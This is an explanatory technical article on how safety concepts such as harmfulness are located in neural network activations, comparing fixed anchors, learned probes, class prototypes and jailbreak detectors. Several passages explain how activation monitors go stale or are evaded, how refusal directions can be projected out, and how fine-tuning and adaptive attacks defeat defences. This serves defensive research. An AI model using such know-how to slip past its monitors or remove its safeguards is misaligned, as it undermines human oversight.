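# Fixed anchors and learned targets for safety concepts in neural networks

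## What it means to fix a concept's direction or let training choose it

Neural networks represent concepts such as harmfulness and honesty in their internal numbers, and developers who want to monitor or control a concept need to know where to find it. They can choose the location before training and train the network to put the concept there. Or they can train on behaviour alone, let the network arrange its internals in whatever way lowers the training loss, and look for the concept afterwards. Most published safety methods fall between these two approaches. These methods differ in how easy the resulting encoding is to interpret, how well it survives further training, and how hard it is to tamper with.

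### Activations, probes and steering vectors

For each input, every layer of a neural network produces a vector of numbers called an activation or representation. In a language model, each layer produces one vector per token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights, the matrices that turn one layer's activation into the next. The usual loss depends only on the network's output, so the activations in the middle layers can take any form that leads to good outputs.

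A direction is a unit vector in the space of activations. The projection of an activation h onto a direction v is the dot product h·v, which measures how far h extends along v. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts can be read off in this way. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. The strong version is false because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The survey also argues that such claims have a definite meaning only relative to a model, a layer, a dataset and a definition of the feature. This matters in practice for safety concepts, because "harmfulness" in an experiment means whatever separates one list of prompts from another.

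The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to take the average activation on examples with the concept and subtract the average on examples without it. The result is the difference-in-means vector. For example, if activations have two coordinates and average (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on benign ones, the difference is (2, 0), which has direction (1, 0).

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from activations. A linear probe has a weight vector w and a threshold, and it flags an input with activation vector h when w·h exceeds the threshold. Researchers first used probes to diagnose what information a frozen model contained, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, and later used them as safety monitors. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes the current form, a lightweight classifier that runs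 on the model's activations while the model generates text. A trained probe's weight vector may not align with the difference in means, because it tends to tilt away from directions along which activations scatter widely, while the difference in means does not depend on scatter.

A steering vector is used to change the activation rather than read it. The developer adds a multiple of the vector to the activation, so that h becomes h + αv, which makes the behaviour more or less likely. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) lists difference-in-means vectors and probe weights among the standard sources of such vectors.

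In the two-dimensional example, projections onto the probe's direction, (1, 0), average 3 for harmful requests and 1 for benign ones, and the threshold is halfway between them at 2. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model on an unrelated task, which leaves the benign mean at (1, 1) but rotates the difference between the means by 60 degrees, from (2, 0) to about (1, 1.73). The harmful mean is now (2, 2.73), so its projection onto (1, 0) falls from 3 to 2, while the benign projection stays at 1. The gap along the old probe's direction has shrunk from 2 to 1 because the cosine of 60 degrees is one half. The average harmful request now lies exactly on the threshold, so the monitor misses half of the harmful requests if activations scatter evenly around their mean. The network still separates the two classes as well as before, and a probe refitted along (0.5, 0.87) recovers the full gap of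 2.

### Who decides the location

Methods differ in how much of the concept's location the developer settles in advance. They fall roughly on a four-step scale:

1. The developer picks a direction before training and adds a loss term that draws labelled examples toward it. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, use the term 1 − z·v, where z is the activation scaled to unit length and v is the chosen direction.
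2. The developer trains a model in the ordinary way, measures a direction in it, and holds that direction fixed through a further training run. Wehner and colleagues give the example of an honesty vector, computed from prompts that tell a model to be honest or to lie, which then guides the training of a small add-on module.
3. The target comes from a frozen reference model, an unchanging copy of the original. The same input goes through both copies, and the loss compares the two activations, typically keeping them close on ordinary text and driving them apart on harmful text. Every input has its own target, and no single direction need stand for the concept. Representation rerouting is of this type; it is one of eight methods for removing hazardous knowledge that Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared.
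4. The loss contains no target in activation space at all. The developer trains on outputs, and any geometry is a by-product, including the refusal direction that governs whether a chat model turns down a request.

Some methods fall between fixing a concept's direction and letting training choose it. A network can have a trainable prototype vector for each class. The loss pulls activations toward the prototypes, and training moves the prototypes too. A contrastive loss pushes the activations for different classes apart without specifying where they should go. Both methods shape the activations, but neither lets the developer choose beforehand where a concept will be located.

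Fixing a readout does not by itself fix the representation it reads. A developer who freezes a probe fixes only w and the threshold, so the activations can still move, as they did in the 60-degree example. Whether a frozen readout holds the representation in place depends on whether it enters the loss. A monitor that only reads the activations does not enter the loss, so it does not constrain them. If the frozen vectors are the network's own final classifier, activations that fail to line up with them produce wrong answers, and gradient descent moves the activations into alignment.

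### Why one direction is cheap to fix and an angle is not

At first sight a direction picked before training looks like a severe imposition, since the network might "want" the concept somewhere else. There is a short argument that it mostly isn't. Let h be an activation and W the weight matrix that reads it, so that the next layer receives Wh. Take any rotation R, that is, a matrix with RᵀR = I. Replace h by Rh and W by WRᵀ. The next layer then receives

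WRᵀRh = Wh,

which is what it received before. In the running example, a quarter turn sends the harmful mean (3, 1) to (−1, 3) and the readout (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the projection is 3 either way.

The same method works for a whole transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Its layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that rotating this stream everywhere and counter-rotating the matrices that read from it leaves the model's output unchanged. The proof needs RMSNorm, a normalisation step that divides each activation by its length, which rotations preserve.

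Choosing a concept's direction in advance doesn't rule out any function the network could have learned, because a rotation can carry any learned direction onto the one the developer chooses. For example, if a network represents harmfulness along a diagonal, another network can compute the same function with harmfulness along the first coordinate axis.

A rotation preserves every dot product, since (Ru)·(Rv) = u·v, so it cannot turn two concepts that lie 60 degrees apart into two at right angles. A developer who fixes two directions therefore also fixes the angle between them, and a different angle might have suited the network better. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) connects the arrangement of related features, such as the months of the year, to which of them occur together in the data. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) offers the hypothesis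 that forcing features to be orthogonal may distort the concepts when their alignment reflects a real relation in meaning.

Forcing two concepts' directions to be orthogonal makes readings and interventions cleaner. Suppose an activation is a₁f₁ + a₂f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the unit directions of the two concepts and a₁ and a₂ are their strengths. Projecting onto f₁ gives a₁ + a₂(f₁·f₂), so the reading of the first concept includes half of a₂ when the directions are 60 degrees apart and none of it when they are 90 degrees apart. However, forcing orthogonality may remove a relation between the concepts that the network was using.

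What follows an activation determines how freely the angles can change without affecting the model's output. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, points out that if only a linear layer with weights W follows, replacing the activation h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ leaves the output the same. D can be any invertible matrix, not only a rotation, so this can change the angles. In a small digit classifier, inserting such a matrix changed the cosine between pairs of activations by 0.13 on average and changed no prediction. In the residual stream, the normalisation step blocks most of these maps, because D stretches some activations more than others and no single matrix downstream can undo that. In standard dot-product attention, nothing similar blocks them for the query and key vectors inside a head. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation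 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that angles measured there are not properties of the function the model computes. An angle between two safety concepts is therefore more meaningful in the residual stream than between queries or keys.

Elementwise operations and LayerNorm also weaken the rotation argument. An elementwise operation treats each coordinate separately. A ReLU, for instance, sets negative coordinates to zero, so rotating before it gives a different result from rotating after it. This does not affect the argument for the residual stream, because the matrix that reads the stream cancels the rotation before the ReLU acts. In the hidden layer where the ReLU operates, however, the coordinate axes are special and a concept's position is no longer arbitrary. LayerNorm, an older relative of RMSNorm that subtracts the mean of the coordinates, has a milder effect. As *Output-aware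 Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, though the network can be rewritten so that neighbouring matrices absorb it.

The other is the optimiser. If a network is rotated before training, each step of plain gradient descent is the rotated version of the step it would have taken without the rotation. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each coordinate's step using a running average of its squared gradient. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows that this breaks the symmetry because squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first. Singh trained pairs of transformers that started out computing the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The pairs stayed matched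 under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, had already found that certain coordinates of the residual stream carry extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Rotating a trained 200-million-parameter model barely changed its loss, so the function it had learned did not depend on the axes. They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and tentatively attributed the extreme values to the Adam optimizer. A follow-up on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent in a 12-million-parameter model, and the special axes disappeared.

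The most useful of these experiments for anchoring is one in which Elhage and colleagues inserted fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers throughout training. The rotated models trained essentially as well as the unmodified one. Although Adam influences which directions features take, changing the stream's orientation did not measurably hurt training at that scale.

The argument is also limited, whatever the optimiser, because it concerns which networks exist, and gradient descent still has to reach one of them. Before training, any orientation is possible. In a finished model, moving one concept to an arbitrary new direction without loss means rotating everything else with it, which changes every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. A short fine-tuning run is unlikely to find that solution and more likely to move the concept onto directions that other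 concepts already occupy. This makes a direction measured in the trained model the natural target for later training, and a newly invented one a poor choice.

### Interpretability, stability and tamper resistance

Interpretability here has three parts, the first of which is whether anyone can read the concept without a search. Finding a direction in a trained model involves choosing example prompts, a layer, a component of that layer, a token position and a formula, and Wehner and colleagues catalogue published methods that differ on all of these. With an anchor, the developer knows the direction beforehand, but not whether it represents the right concept. A direction trained on harmful prompts may respond to violent vocabulary rather than harm, and the developer can only find out by testing it on held-out examples.

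The second part is selectivity, the degree to which an intervention on one concept leaves others unchanged. To test it, researchers remove the concept, usually by subtracting its projection (replacing h with h − (h·v)v), and measure the damage to other concepts. The third part is grading, which means that related concepts should get intermediate readings. For example, a question about mixing household cleaners should fall between a cake recipe and instructions for a nerve agent. Fraser and Wielopolski measure selectivity and grading with one number. They remove a concept, record the error on each input, and compute R², the share of the variation in error explained by the input's similarity to the removed concept. An R² near 1 means that the damage is greatest for inputs most similar to the removed concept and shrinks as similarity decreases.

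Checking whether a direction is stable involves computing the cosine between its earlier and later versions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. This comparison is straightforward across checkpoints of one training run. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares the probe directions fitted at successive training stages of the open Olmo models. But an old monitor can fail even when the cosine is high. If both means in the two-dimensional example move 1.5 units to the left, the direction remains (1, 0) and the cosine remains 1, but the harmful mean now projects to 1.5, below the threshold of 2. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) documents this kind of evasion. Checking stability therefore also requires measuring the old probe's accuracy at its old threshold.

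The rotation argument also makes it hard to compare directions between training runs that start from different random seeds. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared separately trained small transformers and found that their residual streams differed by what looked like a uniformly random rotation. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so equivalent models would look unrelated in a raw comparison. To correct for this, one can run the same inputs through both models, find the rotation that best maps one set of activations onto the other (a Procrustes fit), and apply it before comparing directions. An anchored concept doesn't need this fit because every run shares the anchor. The informative cosine is then between the anchor and each run's difference-in-means vector.

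Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to undo a safety property. Che and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker changes. Input-space attacks change only the prompt. Latent-space attacks edit activations while the model runs, for instance by projecting out a refusal direction. Weight-space attacks change the model itself, most often by fine-tuning on a few harmful examples. Anyone can write a prompt, but the other two kinds of attack generally require the weights or, for fine-tuning, a provider that offers it as a service. A defence can be strong against one kind and weak against another, so a single robustness figure doesn't show which attacks it resists. If a concept's direction is known, a developer can use it to switch the concept off, and so can an attacker with the weights. It is less clear how much this helps the attacker, who may be able to find the direction anyway from a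 difference in means over some example prompts.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils under attack, together with a budget such as the number of fine-tuning steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which uses "tampering" only for changes to weights or activations, adds two requirements. It searches over 40 attack configurations for each pairing of model and attack and reports the worst outcome, since a defence that holds at one learning rate may fail at another. It also counts an attack only if the model loses no more than 10 percent of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test, because a compliant model that has lost its knowledge is of little use to an attacker.

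## Class prototypes in image classifiers and jailbreak detectors

Researchers have compared fixed and learned targets most cleanly in image classification. The last layer of an image classifier holds one vector per class, called a prototype, and the network picks the class whose prototype has the largest dot product with the image's final activation. Researchers can let training adjust the prototypes or freeze them beforehand, without changing the design of the rest of the network.

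### Where ordinary training puts the classes

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained standard networks on seven image datasets and kept training them long after they classified almost every training image correctly. In the last layer, the activations of each class gathered at the class's mean. The means, measured from the average over all classes, approached equal lengths and equal angles between them, and the prototypes lined up with them. By the end, the networks were in effect assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean. This pattern is called neural collapse.

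The means approach a simplex equiangular tight frame, a set of K vectors of equal length, with the same angle between every pair and that angle as wide as possible. If K unit vectors all have pairwise cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. A squared length can't be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1), and the frame reaches that bound. For two classes the cosine is −1, so the vectors are opposite. For three it is −1/2, which puts them 120 degrees apart in a plane. For 100 classes it is −1/99, an angle of 90.6 degrees.

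With only two classes, the class means measured from their midpoint always point in opposite directions, whatever the network has learned. A frame for "harmful" and "benign" is therefore just the difference-in-means direction and its reverse. The equal-angle condition constrains a network only when there are three or more classes.

In neural collapse, the final angles between class prototypes were the same across networks and datasets, so a developer knows them before training and could set the prototypes in advance. Only the prototypes' overall orientation is unknown, and any orientation will do because a network can adapt to a rotation without performing worse.

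### Freezing the frame before training

In *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) fixed the classifier's prototypes as a randomly oriented simplex frame and trained only the layers below it. They expected the largest benefit on imbalanced data, where some classes have far fewer images than others, because fixed prototypes cannot merge. Under cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, a learned prototype moves toward the activations of its own class and away from those of every other class. The second effect dominates for a class with few images. The prototypes of two rare classes move away from nearly the same activations, so they can end up almost identical.

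They also analyzed a simplified model that treats each activation as a free variable of bounded length rather than the output of a network. They proved that, with the frame frozen, the loss is lowest when every activation points along its own class's prototype, however unequal the class sizes are.

Since a frozen frame already separates the classes, Yang and colleagues dropped the part of the loss that pushes activations away from wrong prototypes. For an activation h and prototype w of unit length, their dot-regression loss is

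½(1 − w·h)²,

which is half the square of the term that Fraser and Wielopolski use to draw examples toward a chosen direction. Its gradient moves h only along w, with a strength of 1 − w·h that fades as the two align.

This method changes both the prototypes and the loss. An ablation on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, isolates the effect of the prototypes by using cross-entropy loss throughout. On balanced data, the learned classifier scored 93.1 percent and the frozen frame 92.6 percent. When the rarest class had one image for every 50 in the most common class, the frozen frame did better, scoring 79.5 percent to the learned classifier's 77.6. At one image for every 200, it did much worse, scoring 60.4 percent to the learned classifier's 66.8. Freezing the prototypes alone therefore does not reliably improve results, even on the imbalanced data it was meant for.

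The dot-regression loss changed the result at the most extreme imbalance, where the frozen frame with this loss scored 71.9 percent in the main comparison, against 67.3 for a learned classifier with cross-entropy. Across four datasets, the average gain was 2.0 points with ResNet and 1.1 with DenseNet, both standard architectures. With DenseNet, the frozen frame did slightly worse than the baseline on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

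Much of the benefit was faster training. On an imbalanced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the frozen frame reached 41.8 percent accuracy after 90 passes through the data, compared with 34.6 percent for learned prototypes. After 180 passes, the gap had narrowed to 44.7 versus 44.3 percent because the learned prototypes had had time to separate.

### Fixed positions or fixed lengths

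Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, argue that ordinary training does not reach the simplex frame, so fixing the frame in place could still help. Cross-entropy depends on dot products, which depend on both the angle between vectors and their lengths. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can lower the loss by lengthening the activations, without improving any angle. For example, if three classes sit at uneven angles and every image is classified correctly, multiplying all the activations by ten brings the loss close to zero but leaves the angles just as uneven.

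Koromilas and colleagues measured the shortfall with the effective rank of the class means, roughly the number of dimensions over which the means spread. A perfect frame for CIFAR-100 has an effective rank of 99, and cross-entropy training reached 57.1. Papyan and colleagues found class means closer to a perfect frame, but they trained without random crops and flips of the images. Koromilas and colleagues used both, which may explain part of the difference.

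The remedy is to scale activations and prototypes to unit length, so that only the angles between them affect the loss. An older method, NormFace, does this with learned prototypes. It also drops the constant a classifier adds to each class's score, and divides the dot products by a temperature τ that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between classes.

Koromilas and colleagues connect NormFace to supervised contrastive learning, which has no prototypes in its loss. This loss pulls together the activations of images from the same class and pushes the others apart, and the class means emerge as a by-product. They prove that, with balanced classes and freely movable activations, explicit prototypes and emergent class means have the same optimum, the simplex frame in any orientation. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, using the class means as the classifier gave the same 75.1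 percent accuracy as training a separate linear classifier for 90 passes over the data. On a 100-class subset, the class means reached 86.8 percent and the trained classifier reached 84.8 percent.

Their two new losses keep the prototypes learned and change what the loss compares. NormFace compares each image with K prototypes. The first new loss, NTCE, compares the prototype of the image's class with all M images in the training batch. For image i with activation uᵢ and class prototype w, the loss is

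−log( exp(w·uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(w·uⱼ/τ) ),

where j runs over the batch. This gives thousands of comparisons in a large batch, but the sum includes other images of the same class, so the loss also pushes those images away from their own prototype. The second new loss, NONL, leaves them out of the sum.

The following table gives the main results. "Frozen frame" is the method of Yang and colleagues, with the dot-regression loss.

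| | Cross-entropy | Frozen frame | NormFace | NTCE | NONL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | 72.1 | 72.1 | 72.4 | 72.9 | 73.6 |
| ImageNet-1K accuracy (%) | 75.4 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| Transfer, mean of eight datasets | 67.0 | 54.6 | 68.7 | 68.3 | 70.7 |
| CIFAR-10, rarest class 1/100 of commonest (%) | 70.2 | 71.3 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-100, same imbalance (%) | 37.4 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
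| Error on corrupted images (lower is better) | 80.1 | 79.2 | 77.8 | 77.6 | 77.8 |

The transfer row gives results from freezing each trained network and fitting a new linear classifier to its activations on other datasets. The corruption row covers noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, with errors scaled relative to those of a reference network.

Most of the gain that the new losses, NTCE and NONL, show over cross-entropy on ImageNet-1K, and nearly all of it on corrupted images, comes from fixing the lengths rather than the positions. NormFace, which learns its prototypes, beats cross-entropy by a point on ImageNet-1K, by 1.7 points on transfer and by 2.3 on corrupted images. The frozen frame matches cross-entropy on accuracy, improves a little on corrupted images, and loses 12.4 points on transfer. Fixing the lengths also explains most of the gain in training speed. NormFace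 and the new losses all match the final geometry of cross-entropy in under 7.5 percent of its iterations on four of five measures. On the fifth, the effective rank of the prototypes, NormFace needs 66 percent of the iterations, NTCE 74 percent and NONL 35 percent.

Normalisation doesn't explain all of the results. On imbalanced CIFAR-100, NormFace and the frozen frame both perform worse than cross-entropy, and only the two losses that compare prototypes with the whole batch improve on it.

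The poor transfer of the frozen frame is harder to interpret. Equal angles can't be the cause, because NONL comes closer to equal angles and transfers best. The activations may not have reached their targets. On CIFAR-100, the average squared distance between an activation and its prototype was 0.59 with the frozen frame and 0.01 with NormFace. For unit vectors, those distances correspond to angles of about 45 and 6 degrees. Training a frozen frame with NormFace's loss would test this explanation, but the comparison doesn't include that combination. The evidence against fixed prototypes in general is therefore weaker than the evidence against this way of training toward them.

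Some of the smaller differences in the table are also within noise. Over five random seeds on CIFAR-100, cross-entropy averaged 72.16 percent (standard deviation 0.20) and NormFace averaged 72.32 percent (standard deviation 0.17). NONL's 73.38 percent is clearly higher. The ImageNet-1K figures are from single runs, and NONL needs large batches. With 2,048 images per batch, it scored 75.0 percent, below cross-entropy.

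### Reserving places for classes that arrive later

Fixed targets have a much stronger record when training continues on new material. In class-incremental learning, classes arrive in successive sessions, and the network keeps at most a few stored examples of the old ones. If the prototypes are learned, training makes room for each new class by moving the old prototypes away from the activations they used to match, and accuracy on the old classes falls. The opposite happened in the earlier 60-degree example, where the probe became stale because the activations moved while the readout stayed still.

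*Neural Collapse Terminus* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by laying out a frame for all classes at the start. Each new class is assigned an unused vertex, and the old classes keep theirs. A sudden pull toward a distant vertex can disrupt what the network has already learned, so the full method starts each prototype at the current class mean and moves it gradually to the reserved vertex.

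The experiment used 100 ImageNet classes with 25 incremental sessions. Average accuracy over the sessions was 53.0 percent with learned prototypes, 73.6 percent with the frozen frame and 75.0 percent with the gradual version. Most of the gain comes from the prototypes, since the gradual version still scored 72.1 percent when trained with the learned baseline's loss functions.

An experiment with only five images per new class gives a cleaner comparison because it changes only the prototypes and keeps the same network and loss. On miniImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the frozen frame raised accuracy after the last session from 50.0 to 56.7 percent. The drop in accuracy between the first and last sessions shrank from 34.5 points to 28.2. The frozen frame also had higher accuracy after the last session on CIFAR-100 and on a dataset of bird species.

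The developer doesn't need to know the number of classes in advance. With 100 classes, a frame with 1,000 vertices scored 74.7 percent over the 25 sessions, almost as much as a frame with exactly 100 vertices. The precise angle between prototypes also seems to matter little, and keeping them fixed brings a larger benefit. Prototypes frozen at right angles scored 72.2 percent, against 73.6 percent for the frozen simplex frame, but the angles in the two arrangements differ by only 0.6 degrees at 100 classes.

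A safety developer could in principle reserve directions for kinds of misuse that have not yet appeared in the training data. However, every training session in these experiments used the reserved vertices as targets, and most also reused stored data from earlier sessions. Someone who fine-tunes a released model has no reason to do either, so the results show stability only when the developer is trying to preserve it.

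Reserved places can also favour new classes over old ones. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-and-Conquer for Enhancing Unlabeled Learning*, reserved a frame for a setting where most images have no labels. On the bird dataset, average accuracy rose from 44.4 to 55.4 percent for new classes but fell from 72.0 to 71.1 percent for the original ones. The drop for the original classes was larger in the last session, from 69.1 to 66.7 percent. The frame was one of three additions, and in a separate ablation their scheme for guessing missing labels contributed more than the frame.

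### Preset centres under attack

*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause a wrong answer. The defence, called the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, is based on the idea that tight, well-separated classes should resist such changes. It places the class centres as far apart as possible before training, then penalises half the squared distance, ½‖z − μ‖², between an image's activation z and its class centre μ.

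If the centres are trainable and the distance is the only loss, the network can bring it to zero by shrinking all activations and centres to the origin. Earlier work therefore had to combine the distance with cross-entropy. Preset centres can't shrink, so the distance can be the only loss. Pang and colleagues reported significantly better robustness, including against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence.

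The result did not hold up. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences it examined, including this one, and reduced their accuracy to substantially below the original claims. It used existing attack techniques, adapting the objective and the optimiser to each defence. The attacker could read the weights but changed only the image, so these were input-space attacks.

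The preset centres determine where the network maps its training images, but they don't limit how far a small change to an image can move its activation, which is what an attacker exploits. The better scores on corrupted images in Koromilas and colleagues don't show that the centres provide such a limit, because the noise and fog were not chosen to fool the network.

### Prototypes for harmful prompts

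*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) uses prototypes to detect prompts that try to get a chat model to produce harmful output. The detector converts the text into a single vector with a separate sentence encoder, so it doesn't depend on the chat model's activations.

Contrastive training first separates the harmful examples from the benign ones. A clustering algorithm then divides each group into four to twelve clusters, and the cluster centres become the prototypes, which stay fixed from then on. The detector scores a new prompt by its distances to the nearest harmful and nearest benign prototypes, and flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

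On prompts from the same dataset, the prototypes did about as well as a linear classifier trained on the same encoder. The prototypes reached 94.1 percent accuracy on WildGuardMix and 95.2 percent on WildJailbreak, two collections that include adversarial prompts, while the classifier reached 94.4 and 95.5 percent. On BeaverTails, which labels pairs of questions and answers, the prototypes reached 80.5 percent and the classifier 82.2 percent. Contrastive training made a much larger difference than the choice between prototypes and a linear classifier, raising the prototype detector's accuracy by 9 to 18 points.

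Qiu and Li tested the detectors on unfamiliar attacks by building them on one dataset and running them on another, in twelve combinations of four datasets. Average accuracy fell to 71.9 percent for the prototypes and 70.3 percent for the classifier. The prototypes flagged 32.6 percent of benign inputs, compared with 47.3 percent for the classifier, but missed 26.1 percent of harmful ones, compared with 16.7 percent.

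This looks more like a shift in threshold than a better representation of harm. The probability that a detector ranks a random harmful input above a random benign one does not depend on the threshold, and it was almost the same for both detectors, 0.769 and 0.764. The experiment used unfamiliar data but no attacks designed against the prototypes, so it is unclear whether this detector would pass the kind of evaluation that the preset centres failed.

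### When equal angles are the wrong geometry

A simplex frame treats all classes as equally different. Papyan and colleagues describe this symmetry as a strength, because no two classes are easier to confuse than any other two. But some kinds of harm are more alike than others. Phishing is closer to fraud than to nerve agents, and all three differ from harmless content such as a cake recipe.

If a developer assigns benign requests, phishing, fraud and nerve agents to the four vertices of a frame, every pair of vertices has a cosine of −1/3. This separates the classes, but it removes graded readings of how similar they are. A fraud request exactly on its vertex reads −0.33 on the phishing direction, and so does a cake recipe on the benign vertex, even though fraud is more similar to phishing.

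This loss of similarity appears harmless when the task is only to name known classes. On 200 bird species, many of which look alike, the frozen frame of Yang and colleagues raised a mid-sized network's accuracy from 85.5 to 86.1 percent. But Koromilas and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that collapsed activations may lose the distinctions within a class, and they did not test for this. A detector that has collapsed all harmful inputs to a single point could have trouble separating fraud from weapons if its developer later wants to.

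Qiu and Li tried the opposite, pushing subgroups of harm apart. After the first round of training, they clustered the harmful examples and trained the encoder to separate the clusters from each other and from benign text. On WildGuardMix, the separation score among harmful clusters rose from 0.22 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. But the score between harmful and benign text fell from 0.91 to 0.47, and the prototype detector's ranking measure fell from 0.986 to 0.961. The pattern was the same on BeaverTails, where the ranking measure fell from 0.877 to 0.833. On the fourth dataset, which contains multi-turn attacks, the ranking measure rose slightly, but accuracy on complete prompts fell from 93.4 to 89.7 percent.

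This is only indirect evidence about simplex frames, because the clusters came from an algorithm rather than a list of harms, and training pushed them apart without imposing exact angles. It suggests that separating kinds of harm from each other competes with separating harm from everything else. If a detector only needs to tell harmful inputs from benign ones, a single harmful–benign direction may be a better target than a vertex for every category.

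## Sparse Concept Anchoring: choosing a direction before training

Sparse Concept Anchoring draws labelled examples toward one direction chosen in advance, so it doesn't impose equal angles on a whole set of classes. Fraser and Wielopolski label only a tiny share of the training examples, and ordinary training arranges everything else.

Earlier methods needed more supervision. A concept bottleneck model has a layer with one dimension for each predefined concept, and the original version needed labels for all of them. Concept whitening replaces batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations, with a transformation that aligns a layer's axes with concepts, using a set of examples for each concept. Fraser and Wielopolski note that the dimensions of a concept bottleneck model may not correspond to meaningful features of the input, so assigning a concept to a dimension in advance doesn't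 guarantee that the dimension will represent it.

### The loss, term by term

The method was developed on autoencoders. An encoder compresses the input x into a short vector z. The network then scales z to unit length, giving ẑ = z/‖z‖, and a decoder is trained to rebuild x from ẑ. Every ẑ lies on a sphere, and its dot product with a unit direction v is the cosine of the angle between them. The scaling is part of the architecture, so it applies to every sample throughout training.

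The loss combines the reconstruction error with up to five other terms. D stands for a set of coordinates reserved for a concept.

| Term | Formula | Samples affected |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | ‖x − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the output | all |
| Separation | average of (ẑᵢ·ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs in the batch | all |
| Anchor | 1 − ẑ·v | labelled only |
| Subspace | sum of ẑₖ² over coordinates outside D | labelled only |
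| Anti-anchor | max(0, ẑ·v) | all |
| Anti-subspace | sum of ẑₖ² over coordinates in D | all |

The separation term stops activations from bunching together. It raises the cosine similarity of each pair to the power of 100, so it acts almost entirely on near-duplicates. A pair with cosine 0.99, about 8 degrees apart, contributes 0.37, while a pair with cosine 0.9, about 26 degrees apart, contributes 0.00003. Unlike a simplex frame, which fixes the angle between every pair, this term lets the reconstruction loss determine most angles.

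The anchor term is 0 when a labelled example points along v, 1 when the example is at right angles to v and 2 when it points the opposite way. The subspace term is for concepts that one direction can't capture, such as hue, which forms a circle. It draws labelled examples into a chosen plane without specifying where in the plane they should go.

The anti-anchor and anti-subspace terms reserve space by pushing samples away. They need no labels because they act on every sample, including examples of the concept itself, so they work against the anchor. Suppose the anchor is the first axis, and a pure example of the concept has first coordinate a. If the example carries a label 8 percent of the time, as pure red does in the experiments below, its average loss from the two competing terms is

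0.08·λ₁(1 − a) + λ₂a²,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of the anchor and anti-subspace terms. This is lowest at a = 0.04·λ₁/λ₂. If the other terms have no effect, the anchor needs 25 times the weight of the repulsion to bring the concept all the way to the axis.

Fraser and Wielopolski deal with this conflict by changing the weights on the loss terms during training. In the design that uses repulsion, the anti-subspace term is strong at first and clears the axis. The anchor term becomes dominant around step 200 of 1,500, and the anti-subspace weight is near zero from step 750. They found no constant weights that worked well for any of their experiments, and they tuned the schedules by hand while watching the geometry develop. That would be hard with a language model, where a single training run is expensive and nobody can plot the activations in full.

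### Removing red from an autoencoder

The test data are colours, each given by red, green and blue values between 0 and 1. The encoder maps these three numbers to four coordinates on the unit sphere, with red anchored to (1, 0, 0, 0). In the main suppression experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski also pulled vivid colours into the plane of the first two axes, which makes the arrangement look like a colour wheel. A version without this constraint gave similar results.

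The labels are deliberately sparse and noisy. Pure red receives the label "red" 8 percent of the time, and the probability falls steeply as a colour becomes darker or gains green or blue. Each run used about 83 labels for 96,064 training samples, or 0.09 percent.

That percentage is weak evidence of how many labels a developer would need to anchor harmfulness. The samples are repeated draws from a grid of 512 colours, so each colour appears about 188 times and pure red gets about 15 labels, all on identical inputs. Harmful requests vary widely.

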